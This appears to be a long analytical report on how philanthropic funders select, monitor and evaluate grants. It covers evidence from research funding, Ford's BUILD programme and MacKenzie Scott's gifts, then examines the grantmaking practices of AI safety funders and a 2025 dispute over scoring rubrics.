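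The number of Australian papers clearly rose, but the formula's effect on their quality is unproven. Neither side in the dispute has a comparison like the one between English and Scottish hospitals, in which Scotland's similar system carried on without the new pressure.

Norway also paid for publications, but paid more for those in prestigious outlets. According to *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations, impact did not fall there and output did not shift towards lower-impact journals. The harm from a count may therefore depend on what it includes. The review also warns that scientists may cite each other more heavily under systems that count citations instead of papers, which would make citations a worse guide to quality, as Goodhart's law predicts.

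### Milestones that a director can change

ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds risky energy research, sets milestones, but when a team misses one, the programme director can revise it, extend the project or end it. Suppose a team has promised a battery that survives 1,000 charges by month 18, and its cells fail after 600. A fixed rule would treat this failure the same way whatever its cause, but the director can take the cause into account. If a seal is faulty, she can allow another six months. If the chemistry itself is breaking down, she can agree on a different chemistry or stop the work.

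A milestone used this way provides the early feedback that Manso considers essential. But the director's discretion conflicts with his finding that a funder sometimes does best by promising not to end a project, even if ending it would look sensible later. A director who is free to stop the work can't easily make that promise, and a team that doubts her patience may choose a safer battery from the start. She also has to understand the chemistry well enough to tell a faulty seal from a hopeless idea. Relying on her judgment carries a further risk, since the Nigerian study of civil servants attributed part of the harm it found to subjective appraisal by superiors.

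### The count, the deadline or the penalty?

The evidence points most strongly to the penalty for a poor start. In the lemonade experiment, a threat to end the game cut the share of volunteers who found the best location from 80 to 45 percent, although both groups saw the same figures and earned the same share of late profits. The penalty can also be a lost reward. Volunteers who earned a share of every round's profits faced no threat, but a poor start reduced their earnings, and they did just as badly.

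A deadline matters largely because it determines when researchers can lose their funding. The Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, so a review at year three would probably do little harm if it only gave them advice, and much more if their funding depended on it. This is an inference, because the study did not vary the length of the appointment separately from the other terms. The case against publication counts is the weakest of the three. Australia's formula tied money to every paper, and researchers still disagree about whether quality suffered.

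Penalties sometimes work. The village teachers in Rajasthan already knew what they had to do but were often absent. When they lost pay for each day they missed, their pupils learned more. Penalizing early failure is much more dangerous when the person doing the work still has to find out what will succeed.

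## What can a funder ask for instead, and does it work?

A funder that doesn't want to punish early failure can commit money for longer and let the grantee decide how to spend it. It can also replace written reports with conversations, send someone afterwards to find out what a campaign changed, or pick capable people and leave them to work. Most of the evidence for these alternatives comes from grantees, who have reason to speak well of a funder that gave them money on easy terms.

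### Five years of money and a two-line budget

In 2016 the Ford Foundation began BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks), a programme for organisations that work on social justice. Each organisation received five years of support. One budget line covered general costs, and another paid for strengthening the organisation in ways it chose, such as better accounting. Devex's *What Ford's $2B trust-based initiative can teach fundraisers today* describes grantees in poorer countries who were used to itemised budgets and at first struggled with such an open one. Ford also offered training and meetings with other grantees.

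Fundar, a Mexican research and advocacy group, used its grant to help the parents of 43 students who disappeared after a mass kidnapping in 2014. The group had never done such work, and its staff thought that groups without this kind of support might not have been able to respond.

Ford hired a consultancy, NIRAS, to evaluate the programme. For *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD*, Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues (2025) surveyed all 289 organisations whose grants began between 2016 and 2019 and received 110 complete replies. Of these, 83 percent credited BUILD "to a large extent" with helping them achieve their mission, up from 70 percent in 2021. That is about 91 organisations, or 31 percent of the 289. Those that didn't complete the survey may have been just as pleased, but satisfied grantees may also have been more likely to reply, and the evaluators' 6 percent margin of error accounts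 only for chance, not for this bias. Organisations Ford had stopped funding were as likely to answer as those it still supported, which is some reassurance.

Ford could have created a control group by drawing lots among equally suitable organisations, or by starting some grants two years later than others, as Rwanda did with its clinics. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues are too pessimistic when they state that Ford's way of making grants and its grantees' work rule one out. Without a comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the longer grants from that of the unrestricted budgets or the training. BUILD also doesn't show what happens when reporting stops, because its grantees still sent Ford narrative and financial reports.

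The evaluators had planned to check grantees' finances against their accounts but found enough data for only 22 of them. Seventeen of those had larger reserves than before. On average, reserves would last four months longer, but the median gain was only 0.9 months, so a few organisations account for most of the improvement. In the survey, half of grantees reported no harm to their finances from BUILD in 2021, but only 15 percent did in 2024. Thirty-eight percent said that not knowing whether Ford would fund them again had disrupted their planning. An organisation may also have a larger payroll by the time a five-year grant ends, and 30 percent said they could not sustain the growth that BUILD had paid for.

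The Ford Foundation's website lists "BUILD is effective" among its lessons, which is more than its evaluators' methods can establish. Devex's *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't* reports that Ford has since decided to end the programme but to use flexible support in most of its grants. General support had already grown from a third of Ford's grant budget in 2015 to 80 percent in 2022, according to the foundation's *What We've Built with BUILD*.

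### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The American billionaire MacKenzie Scott has loosened the conditions further. In five years she gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations. For most of these gifts, her team researched the organisations without telling them, then surprised them with money they could spend on anything, at any time, with little or no reporting. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) concludes a three-year study of the recipients for the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP). The median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the recipient's budget for the previous year, compared with a median grant of $123,000 in CEP's data on larger foundations.

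Leaders of 813 organisations, 43 percent of those eligible, answered the final survey. Seventy percent of them thought the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission or would do so, and only 2 percent had experienced a major problem with it. The first year's survey had similar results, with 277 replies from more than 700 organisations (Fortune 2022).

More than 60 percent of the 243 foundation leaders CEP surveyed worried that recipients would face a sudden drop in income once they had spent the gift. Only 7 percent of recipients expected a lot of difficulty in covering the continuing costs, and another 21 percent expected some. It is too early to conclude that the foundation leaders are wrong, because even the organisations that received their gifts in 2020 had typically spent only 60 percent of the money.

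Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found a comparison group, at least for finances, although the BUILD evaluators had thought this impossible. They used tax filings to match American recipients with other nonprofits of similar size, field and sources of income. Two years after the gift, recipients' spending had grown by nearly 50 percent, against about 25 percent for the others, and their reserves would last twice as long. An organisation that receives most of a year's budget in one payment will have more to spend and save whether or not it uses the money well. The matching also can't account for good leadership or a strong record, both of which Scott's team looked for. To learn whether giving without conditions helps, a researcher would have to compare these organisations with others that received the same amount with conditions attached.

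The reported failure rate looks too low. About half of the leaders said the gift had let them take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Of those who had started new programmes, fewer than 1 percent called them unsuccessful and 26 percent said it was too early to tell. Risky projects normally fail more often than that. Either the risks were small, or leaders were reluctant to admit failure even to a researcher who had no say over their funding.

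Although nobody required it, 68 percent of the organisations still collected some information about what the gift had achieved, most often the number of people they served. Two percent ran a randomised trial. Scott's team had also looked for "measurement and evidence of outcomes" when it chose recipients, and one leader believed the team had picked the organisation because of its tax return and yearly data. So Scott could do without reports partly because earlier funders and the tax authorities had asked for them.

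CEP itself received $10 million from Scott. It paid for the study with other donors' money, including some from Ford, and left itself out of the survey.

### Talking instead of writing

In *Why Do We Bother?* (2021), Kevin Bolduc, a vice president of CEP, suggests that foundations throw out reporting as it exists. He points out that American rules don't require a foundation to collect reports on most of its grants. Instead, the funder and the grantee would discuss at the start how the grantee will judge its own results, and later talk through a few questions that both want answered. The funder would then share what it learned with others in the field. He advises funders not to ask a question if they aren't willing to discuss the answer.

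Foundation staff have given him several reasons for leaving reports unread. A report often arrives when the programme officer is already discussing the next grant. She may know most of what it contains from earlier calls, and reading it is never the most urgent job of the day. A conversation solves some of this, because she can have it before deciding on renewal and ask about whatever she doesn't know.

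In CEP's surveys, about 60 percent of grantees had discussed their report with the funder, and these grantees often rated the funder higher on many other questions. As with Buteau and Chu's earlier figures, this may be because funders talk most to grantees they already get on with. The ratings also measure how grantees feel about the process, so a funder that believed everything it heard might be rated highly without learning anything.

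A foundation could test the idea cheaply by choosing half of its grantees at random for a conversation and asking the rest for a written report. Somebody who knew neither group could then visit a few grantees from each and check which group's accounts were more accurate. The foundation should also record whether anything it heard changed a decision. Notes also matter because programme officers leave. Without a record of what a grantee promised and what went wrong, the next officer has to start again or rely on the grantee's memory.

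### Working backwards from what changed

Suppose a group campaigns for two years for a law that would make every town publish its tenders, and parliament passes one. The group, a business federation and a newspaper that exposed a rigged contract all claim credit. Evaluators have two methods for assessing such claims, and often combine them.

Outcome harvesting, which the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau and several colleagues developed in the 2000s, starts from what happened rather than what the group promised. The evaluator reads emails, minutes and press reports, interviews the staff, and lists changes in what particular people or institutions did. "Politicians became more aware of corruption" is too vague to check. A usable entry would be "In March, the chair of the finance committee added publication to a bill after previously opposing it." The list should also include setbacks, such as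 the mayors' association withdrawing its support in May.

The evaluator then traces the group's part in each change. In this invented case, the group sent the chair a draft clause in early January, and the bill contains the same unusual exemption for emergency repairs.

In contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne introduced around 2000, evaluators ask what else could explain the change and what evidence would tell the explanations apart. The newspaper published its story in February, but the committee's minutes show that the chair had already asked for legal advice on the group's clause on 20 January. The story therefore can't explain her first interest in publication, although it may explain why a majority later voted for the bill.

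Finally, the evaluator interviews people who gain nothing if the group gets another grant, such as the committee's clerk, a politician who voted against the bill and a reporter who covered it. She asks each of them why the chair changed her mind and mentions the group only afterwards, because people tend to agree politely with a suggestion. She also finds some of them herself, since the group would recommend its friends.

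A funder that counts meetings is relying on weaker evidence than the shared exemption provides. Suppose the evaluator starts by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the group's draft shaped the clause. She would expect to find a record of a meeting with the chair in 95 percent of cases where the draft had mattered, but also in 80 percent of cases where it hadn't, so finding one would raise the chance only to about 34 percent. She would expect to find the shared exemption in 80 percent of cases where the draft had mattered but in only 5 percent where it hadn't, so finding it alone would raise the chance from 30 to about 87 percent.

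The evaluator can conclude that the group probably wrote part of the law, but not how much credit it deserves or whether parliament would have passed a similar law a year later without it. The group's impact in Ebrahim's sense therefore remains unknown. The method also takes weeks of skilled work and is of little use to a group that has spent two years preparing for an opportunity that hasn't come. Staff can create evidence for the evaluator in advance, for example by emailing drafts to every politician so that they can later claim credit for whatever passes.

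The evidence for both methods consists largely of examples from evaluators who use them. A funder could test how reliable the methods are by having two evaluators study the same campaign separately and comparing their conclusions.

### Judging the advocate

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation policy director Mark Schmitt argue against giving much weight to any single campaign. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on greenhouse gases, which both lasted more than a decade, had plenty of money and built broad coalitions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the greenhouse gas bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

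If luck matters that much, even a long record is weak evidence of a group's skill. Suppose a skilled group wins 15 percent of its campaigns and a less skilled one wins 5 percent. After ten campaigns, about 20 percent of the skilled groups will have won nothing (0.85 to the tenth power), and about 40 percent of the less skilled groups will have won at least once.

Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to support many different organisations, accept that most bets will fail, and judge the whole collection over the longest period they can. That period should include the years after a law passes, since reforms can unravel, as the American tax reform of 1986 did. Funders should assess a single organisation by its strategic capacity, meaning its ability to notice political changes, understand its opponents and adapt. A programme officer can read the group's work herself and ask people in the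 field whom politicians listen to. She also needs to know the field well enough to interpret what she finds. For example, a group that keeps losing young staff may be badly run, or it may be training people whom more prominent organisations want to hire.

They acknowledge that reputation is flawed evidence because competitors judge one another too harshly, friends judge too kindly, and every advocate has reason to exaggerate. They are less careful when they claim that political outcomes have vindicated the conservative foundations whose staff read grantees' work instead of demanding figures. They don't compare these foundations with ones that did demand figures.

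*Assessing Advocacy*, a reply also published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's research to question how far anyone should trust such judgment. Kahneman found that experts develop reliable intuition when events are regular enough to predict and the experts get long practice, as in chess. Teles and Schmitt themselves argue that politics is irregular and that it is rarely clear who deserves credit. If they are right, a programme officer has little chance to learn from her mistakes, and her judgment may favour whatever is recent or familiar.

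The reply describes a checklist that Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy, developed with funders and campaigners. It scores a campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions, including a strong leader, an influential coalition, powerful supporters inside government and an opportunity to act. The scores give rough chances that the proposal will get onto the political agenda, become law and take effect, and the funder multiplies the three. With invented chances of 80, 50 and 90 percent, the campaign has a 36 percent chance of success. If a grant would raise the chance of becoming law to 70 percent, the overall chance would rise by about 14 percentage points, to about 50 percent.

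The scores are less precise than they look, because they come from the same kind of experts whose intuition is in doubt. But a funder who uses the checklist has to ask the same questions about a stranger as about a friend, and ends up with a forecast that somebody can check. If a foundation gives many campaigns a 70 percent chance of success, about seven in ten should succeed.

Some of Scott's recipients say they were at a disadvantage with funders who rely on people they know. One of them, a leader of colour, told CEP that it was hard to get recognition without knowing the board members or programme officers of major foundations. Scott's researchers found the leader's organisation without an introduction.

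Funders might instead look at the measures an organisation already uses to improve its own work. Teles likes the idea, but in an interview for *A shield not a sword*, published by the consultancy Firetail, he worried that these measures would become an audit once the donor started looking at them. Goodhart's law would predict the same.

### When not to measure impact

In 2018, Mary Kay Gugerty, who studies nonprofits, and Dean Karlan, an economist who has spent much of his career measuring impact through randomised trials, published a list of reasons not to measure it. They argue that an organisation should hold off if its programme is still changing, if it can't find a fair comparison group, if it works in too few places to detect an effect, or if earlier studies have already answered the question. They say it should still track whether it delivers what it planned and whether people use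 what it provides.

They propose four tests for any data an organisation thinks of collecting. Data are *credible* if they measure what they are meant to and the analysis is sound. They are *actionable* if someone has committed to act on them, *responsible* if their benefits outweigh the money and time they take, including the time of the people who answer the questions, and *transportable* if the lessons would help other programmes.

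In the invented grant for training officials, a count of the people on each course is credible and cheap. It is actionable only if the organisation has already decided how to respond to it, for example by moving the course to another day if fewer than half of those invited turn up. The comparison with forty towns whose officials were not trained costs more, but could pass all four tests if other foundations are considering similar courses. A count of meetings with politicians fails the first test, credibility, if the funder treats it as a sign of influence.

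These tests are sensible principles, but Gugerty and Karlan don't show that organisations that follow them do better work. A strict funder might also find that no figure about a campaign passes them, which would leave it with only its own judgment, and the tests apply to that too. For example, a friendly phone call costs little and may change a decision, but what the grantee said isn't credible until somebody has checked it.

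### Two applicants, one grant

Suppose that the programme officer's eloquent former colleague and the three retired purchasing clerks both apply to run the campaign for a tender law.

| Method | What it can tell the foundation | What it can't tell the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Long unrestricted grant | How the winner uses its freedom, some years later | Which applicant should get the money |
| Conversation | Whether the applicants understand the problem and can explain a setback | Whether their account is true; fluent speakers have an advantage |
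| Outcome harvesting and contribution analysis | What an applicant's earlier work probably helped to change | How much would have changed anyway, or how a new group will perform |
| Judging strategic capacity | Whether an applicant adapts, and whether informed outsiders listen to it | How much of its reputation comes from luck or good connections |
| Gugerty and Karlan's tests | Which figures are worth requesting from both | Which applicant is better |

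The foundation could ask each applicant for one past success and check it. For the clerks, that might mean phoning three of the nine towns they say they helped and asking why each started publishing its tenders. Someone who knows neither applicant could interview both with the same written questions and score the answers before the programme officer gives her opinion. This takes a few days and requires little work from the applicants.

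If the two still look equally good, the foundation could choose by tossing a coin. It would learn nothing from a single toss, but if it settled fifty close decisions this way and followed those it turned down as well as those it funded, it would have the control group that BUILD lacked.

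## How do funders of AI safety work judge and track their grants?

AI safety work aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, training for newcomers, and persuading governments to regulate the companies that build these systems. The work is hard to measure because results come late, many people contribute to them, and the aim is often to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Several of the field's funders ask for little reporting. They rely mostly on their judgement of an applicant before making a grant, and check in only occasionally afterwards. In June 2025 an applicant whose organisation had run out of money objected that these funders had too few stated criteria, whereas most of the grantees described so far had complained of too many.

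### Light check-ins

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly directs the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It practises what it calls hits-based giving, which means accepting that many grants will fail in the hope that a few will succeed on a large scale. It initially assumed that detailed reports on programmes and spending might be useful, but it says it found limited value in them because any one grant's performance isn't very informative when all of them are so risky. It generally makes light check-ins instead.

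Teles and Schmitt made a similar argument about political campaigns. But a report can also explain why a project failed. If a research group gives up on a method, the funder could use the explanation when another applicant proposes it.

Tracking mostly has consequences when a grant comes up for renewal. According to Coefficient Giving, the staff member who investigated a grant may ask for occasional updates after the money is paid, and starts a new investigation as a renewable grant nears its end. A disappointing update can therefore affect the next grant but not the current one. For renewals, the organisation's farm animal welfare team asks groups for a two-year budget, a list of their main accomplishments with evidence of progress towards the grant's goals, and new goals with key results to measure them by. Coefficient Giving can evidently make risky grants and still ask some grantees to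 state their goals.

Applicants for AI work face more questions before a grant than after it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, as it stood in August 2025, began with a form that should take no more than an hour, followed by a full application for the most promising. It listed six considerations:

- whether the applicant has a plausible theory of change
- its track record
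- its strategic judgement
- whether it understands the project's risks
- whether the budget is reasonable
- whether the grant is a suitable size

Staff weighed these criteria "holistically", with no points or stated weights. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the funder would consider renewing it, perhaps at a larger scale, once it had more evidence of success. An organisation that wanted unrestricted money had to meet a higher standard, and its plans had to resemble work it had already done well. A new group was therefore more likely to get money for a specific project. In a separate call for training programmes, events and media, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving promises most decisions within three months and doesn't mention reporting.

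Funders do some of the tracking themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* covers the grantee's leadership, as well as Open Philanthropy staff's reservations about the grant and predictions of how it will go. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, also attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. If grantees never see the predictions, they can't distort their work to meet them, but they also can't use them to plan.

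Open Philanthropy's leaders have also limited how much they second-guess their staff. Under rules the funder published some years ago, a programme officer could make up to 10 percent of grants after only basic checks. For up to another 40 percent, the leaders had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more, but staff didn't have to persuade them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, staff have more reason to investigate when their superiors will not overrule them, which is one reason these rules might help. The funder later adopted a more formal template for internal write-ups.

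### Asking experts to read the papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried a more thorough way to judge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. It asked its own technical advisers and several outside academics to review the institute's papers. The institute studied mathematical questions about how a highly capable AI system would reason. Few people worked on these questions, so the usual signs of academic success meant little.

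It concluded, with some doubt about its own understanding, that the institute had made limited progress and that its research agenda was less promising than others it could support. It compared the work under review to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave the institute $500,000, partly because it thought its assessment might be wrong and partly because the institute had helped draw early attention to AI safety.

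In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave much more, $3.75 million over three years. A respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of a newer result on assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was also funding more groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of one approach.

The reviewers could consider whether the mathematics mattered, which a count of papers cannot measure. But one reviewer's enthusiasm seems to have strongly influenced the second decision, and the rise in funding doesn't show that the first reviewers were wrong, because they had judged different work.

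### One score per application

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, often to individuals and new projects, and relies heavily on part-time managers. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

Suppose the first manager gives a project 4 and two colleagues give it 3 and 1.5. The average is 2.83, which would have passed the old threshold but fails the new one. The applicant could be rejected even if everyone rates the project as highly as they would have before.

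The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), some of whose team had made grants under the Long-Term Future Fund, uses nearly the same procedure, with a threshold between 2.5 and 3. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says the managers worry about harmful grants as well as wasted ones, because an investor can lose at most the money invested, but an AI safety grant could do harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. The fund also values what it might learn from a grant. Its team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI safety, partly to find out whether videos could be useful.

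Averaging managers' scores may work against risky projects, though the fund says it wants them. If one manager scores a project 5 and two others score it 1, the average is 2.33 and the fund rejects it, but it accepts a project that all three score 3. A manager can allow for a small chance of great success when choosing a score, but averaging still favours projects on which managers agree.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several recommenders to judge applications separately. Its software, the S-Process, combines their views on how useful each additional sum would be to each applicant. Recommenders send anonymous comments to applicants, who may ask one round of follow-up questions.

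### Funders that set milestones or schedules

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, comes closer to conventional reporting. As of November 2025, its *Secure AI Grant* awarded about $5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000. Grantees send brief, regular updates on how they have spent the money and how far they have met agreed milestones. Foresight may pay for longer or more expensive projects in instalments, with later payments depending on progress.

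That limits what a small funder can lose on one project. But long projects often use a new method that needs time to work, and Manso's model suggests that penalising early failure would then encourage safer choices. The effect depends largely on whether Foresight and the grantee can change a milestone when the research shows it was the wrong one, as a programme director at ARPA-E can.

The AI company Thinking Machines asks applicants to its *Safety Research Grants* for a one-page project summary and the CVs of the people involved. It judges relevance, feasibility, and how simple and general the method is, and considers whether the measures in a proposed evaluation capture what they are meant to. It then works with researchers for up to six months, giving them access to models and checking in on a schedule that suits the project.

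Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also contributed with several philanthropists to a fund of more than $10 million for independent research. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund invited proposals about a year before announcing the winners in December 2025. It chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million in total. Neither description covers how grantees report or what happens if they fall behind.

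In the table, "not stated" means that the funder's public description leaves the point out, although a grant agreement may cover it.

| Funder | Before the grant | During the grant | At renewal | Payment tied to milestones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Short form, then full application | Occasional updates if staff ask | New investigation | Not stated |
| ARM Fund | Application, scored from −5 to +5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
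| Foresight Institute | Application with budget; technical advisers read strong ones | Regular updates on spending and milestones | Not stated | Sometimes, for longer or larger projects |
| Thinking Machines | One-page summary and CVs | Scheduled check-ins | Not stated | Not stated |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Proposals on set topics | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### A complaint about too few criteria

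Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that funders of AI safety work chose grants by intuition and gave applicants no clear standard to aim for. The Center was a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. His first essay, in May, appealed for donations to keep it open. The Center could not raise enough money, and he announced in the last essay, in June, that it had closed.

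The Center could count many of its activities. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a September 2025 essay by a former staff member, lists more than 400 meetings with congressional staff over two years, eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers, 46 media features, and edits to three draft bills that congressional offices accepted. The essay says "we don't really know" whether this work made a difference.

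Green-Lowe wanted to know which of these numbers mattered to donors. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought an organisation should be able to change for $2 million, and how many meetings it should hold. He wrote that he might have turned the job down or directed the work differently if he had known what donors expected in 2023.

Green-Lowe published the rejections he had received. Open Philanthropy told him that it respected the Center's thinking on policy but doubted its political skill. It said the Center's lobbying record was better than it had first thought, but not strong enough. It also said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organisations, American nonprofits that may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Green-Lowe could match these reasons to at most three of the funder's six published considerations, and the email contained no scores. Longview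 told him that the Center was doing good work but that it had better opportunities, more than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a standard rejection without feedback in March 2024.

Green-Lowe's description of the process as intuition is a little unfair, since Open Philanthropy did give reasons in its email. But a reason such as weak political skill is hard to act on, because it doesn't reveal what the funder had seen or what would have changed its mind.

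Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the outcome, since the funders had rejected him. He also believed they favoured research over advocacy, which was his work. The former colleague's essay gives more weight to the Center's own mistakes. People familiar with the funding told its author that the Center had hired too quickly, put some staff in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members also left early. Other advocacy groups did find money. Given the Center's problems, a scoring system might well have rejected it too.

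Other applicants also struggled to learn what funders wanted. Apart Research, a research group, said it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and feedback. Soren Messner-Zidell of the Brookings Institution negotiated for weeks over a communications project and, according to Green-Lowe, also received no detailed explanation when the funder turned him down.

### What a rubric would settle

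Green-Lowe had spent five years helping about 30 American counties choose which homelessness services to fund. The counties used a rubric, a written list of criteria with a set number of points for each. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their income. Independent judges scored the qualities that nobody could count, and the final scores were public.

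He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar rubrics and score every application, though they could overrule the result if they wrote down why. He estimated that this would cost Open Philanthropy about half a percent of what it spent on AI governance grants, or roughly $600,000 a year.

A rubric for housing has the advantage that an apartment is close to what the funder wants. In advocacy, the choice of weights could decide which group scores higher, and nobody has the evidence to say which weights are right. Suppose one group holds 200 meetings and gets one edit into a bill, while another holds 40 meetings and gets three. If the rubric gives one point for every 20 meetings and two for each edit, the first group wins by 12 points to 8. If each edit earns five points, the second wins by 17 to 15.

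This objection to Green-Lowe's case is weaker than it may seem. A grantmaker who prefers the second group has also decided that edits matter more than meetings, but without a rubric, nobody else can see or question that decision. Green-Lowe made the same point about a foundation whose published criteria he disliked, saying he could criticise its priorities because it had written them down.

His own account of the field weakens his case, though. He argued that funders get very little feedback because AI governance either helps to prevent a catastrophe or doesn't, and they may not find out until it is too late. If so, a funder can't easily learn whether its weights predict success. When a reader challenged him, he accepted that funders could assess the work with more deliberate effort, and suggested tracking edits to bills, as well as endorsements that congressional offices quote in press releases.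 Edits are useful because an evaluator can compare the group's draft with the final text, as with the shared exemption in the invented tender campaign.

He also quoted Ken Thompson of the Gates Foundation on the value of being clear at the start. Thompson was talking about reports on grants already awarded, so his advice supports agreeing on goals with a grantee but has little bearing on scoring applicants.

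### How the grantmakers replied

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite gaming, which is the worry behind Goodhart's law. If funders scored advocacy groups by number of meetings, groups could book hundreds of pointless ones with staff who had little influence. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total was a reasonable guide. He compared a good rubric to a restaurant inspection, where the easiest way to make a kitchen look clean is to clean it.

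A restaurant inspector can see the floor and check the dates on the food, but nobody from the funder attends most meetings with congressional staff, so someone would have to judge their quality from the group's account or from interviews. He also thought that inflating results would rarely be worth the effort for a million-dollar grant, which is hard to accept when the grant may decide whether an organisation survives. Even an honest group might neglect patient work with a few important offices if a rubric gave it more points for meeting with many.

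Still, the risk depends on how much weight the funder gives the score. In the worked example of the training team, a modest reward for the counted activity did little damage. Green-Lowe's rubric would let the funder overrule the total. This would reduce the pressure to chase points but would also make the rubric a less reliable guide for applicants.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund instead replied that the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately employed people with different principles, and he doubted that any functioning fund had formal ones. Green-Lowe showed that this doubt was mistaken by citing foundations that publish scoring rubrics. The manager's reason for not having universal criteria is more persuasive, because managers who disagree may support a wider range of projects than a single rubric would allow. But each manager could instead publish their own criteria,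 as Green-Lowe proposed. The fund also averages scores, which removes some of the variety that the manager was defending.

The former colleague's essay argues that funders often favour organisations with immediate, concrete outputs, which puts ambitious advocacy at a disadvantage. This seems to contradict Green-Lowe's claim, but both could be right, since a grantmaker without written criteria may favour whatever is easiest to see. The former colleague had little to do with the Center's fundraising, though, so the essay is weak evidence of how funders decide.

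### Micro-dooms per dollar

Another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects by the number of "micro-dooms" they prevent, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points prevents 100 micro-dooms. Dividing that number by the project's cost gives a figure that a funder could use to compare research, advocacy and public communication.

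Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing law would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 micro-dooms. A group spends $2 million and raises the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. It has prevented 10 micro-dooms, or five per million dollars. An increase of 0.01 points would give 0.5 per million dollars, and an increase of one point would give 50. Nobody could use the group's record to tell which of these increases it had achieved, because the law would almost certainly fail in all three cases.

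At least one major donor had told Green-Lowe that it used similar reasoning, asking how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He couldn't see why this counted against the Center, whose laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. Two reasonable people could reach opposite conclusions here by choosing different but plausible small probabilities that the laws would pass.

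When Green-Lowe asked the manager about micro-dooms again in 2025, the manager had become more sceptical. He now thought cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses, and he believed most of his colleagues agreed. Green-Lowe replied that a rough estimate with honest margins of error would still be better than none, and that funders only needed to compare orders of magnitude. However, the uncertainty in the example spans two orders of magnitude.

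He argued that if funders couldn't manage even that, they should stop choosing between individual projects and fund every plausible one in the best category, which he thought was advocacy. This doesn't follow, because a grantmaker who can't estimate a group's effect on the risk of catastrophe may still notice that its staff keep leaving or that its draft laws contain mistakes. Choosing the best category would also require the kind of estimate he assumed funders couldn't make.

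### More grantmakers

Green-Lowe also blamed the problem on the grantmakers' backgrounds. He found almost nobody on five funders' AI safety teams who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. Most had come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He urged funders to hire people with experience of ordinary philanthropy and politics, and to add staff if their current staff had no time to give feedback.

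Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, replied that few capable people want to make grants full time. A fund can hire part-timers, but checking the judgement of someone who will work quarter time takes just as long as checking that of a full-time hire. Green-Lowe asked whether experienced foundation staff could handle budgets and performance targets while part-time advisers assessed the technical research. That would meet part of Habryka's objection, since judging a budget doesn't require expertise in AI.

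Some funders have since tried to expand or improve their teams. The former colleague's essay praised recent hiring of people with policy experience, especially at Longview. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for applicants to Coefficient Giving, said the organisation had extended its deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied. It also argued that grantmakers in this field can learn from experience. Coefficient Giving's staff had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, had seen what those grants did or didn't achieve, and had private information about grantees. How much they learned would depend on how closely they followed each grant, and the organisation had chosen to keep its check-ins light.

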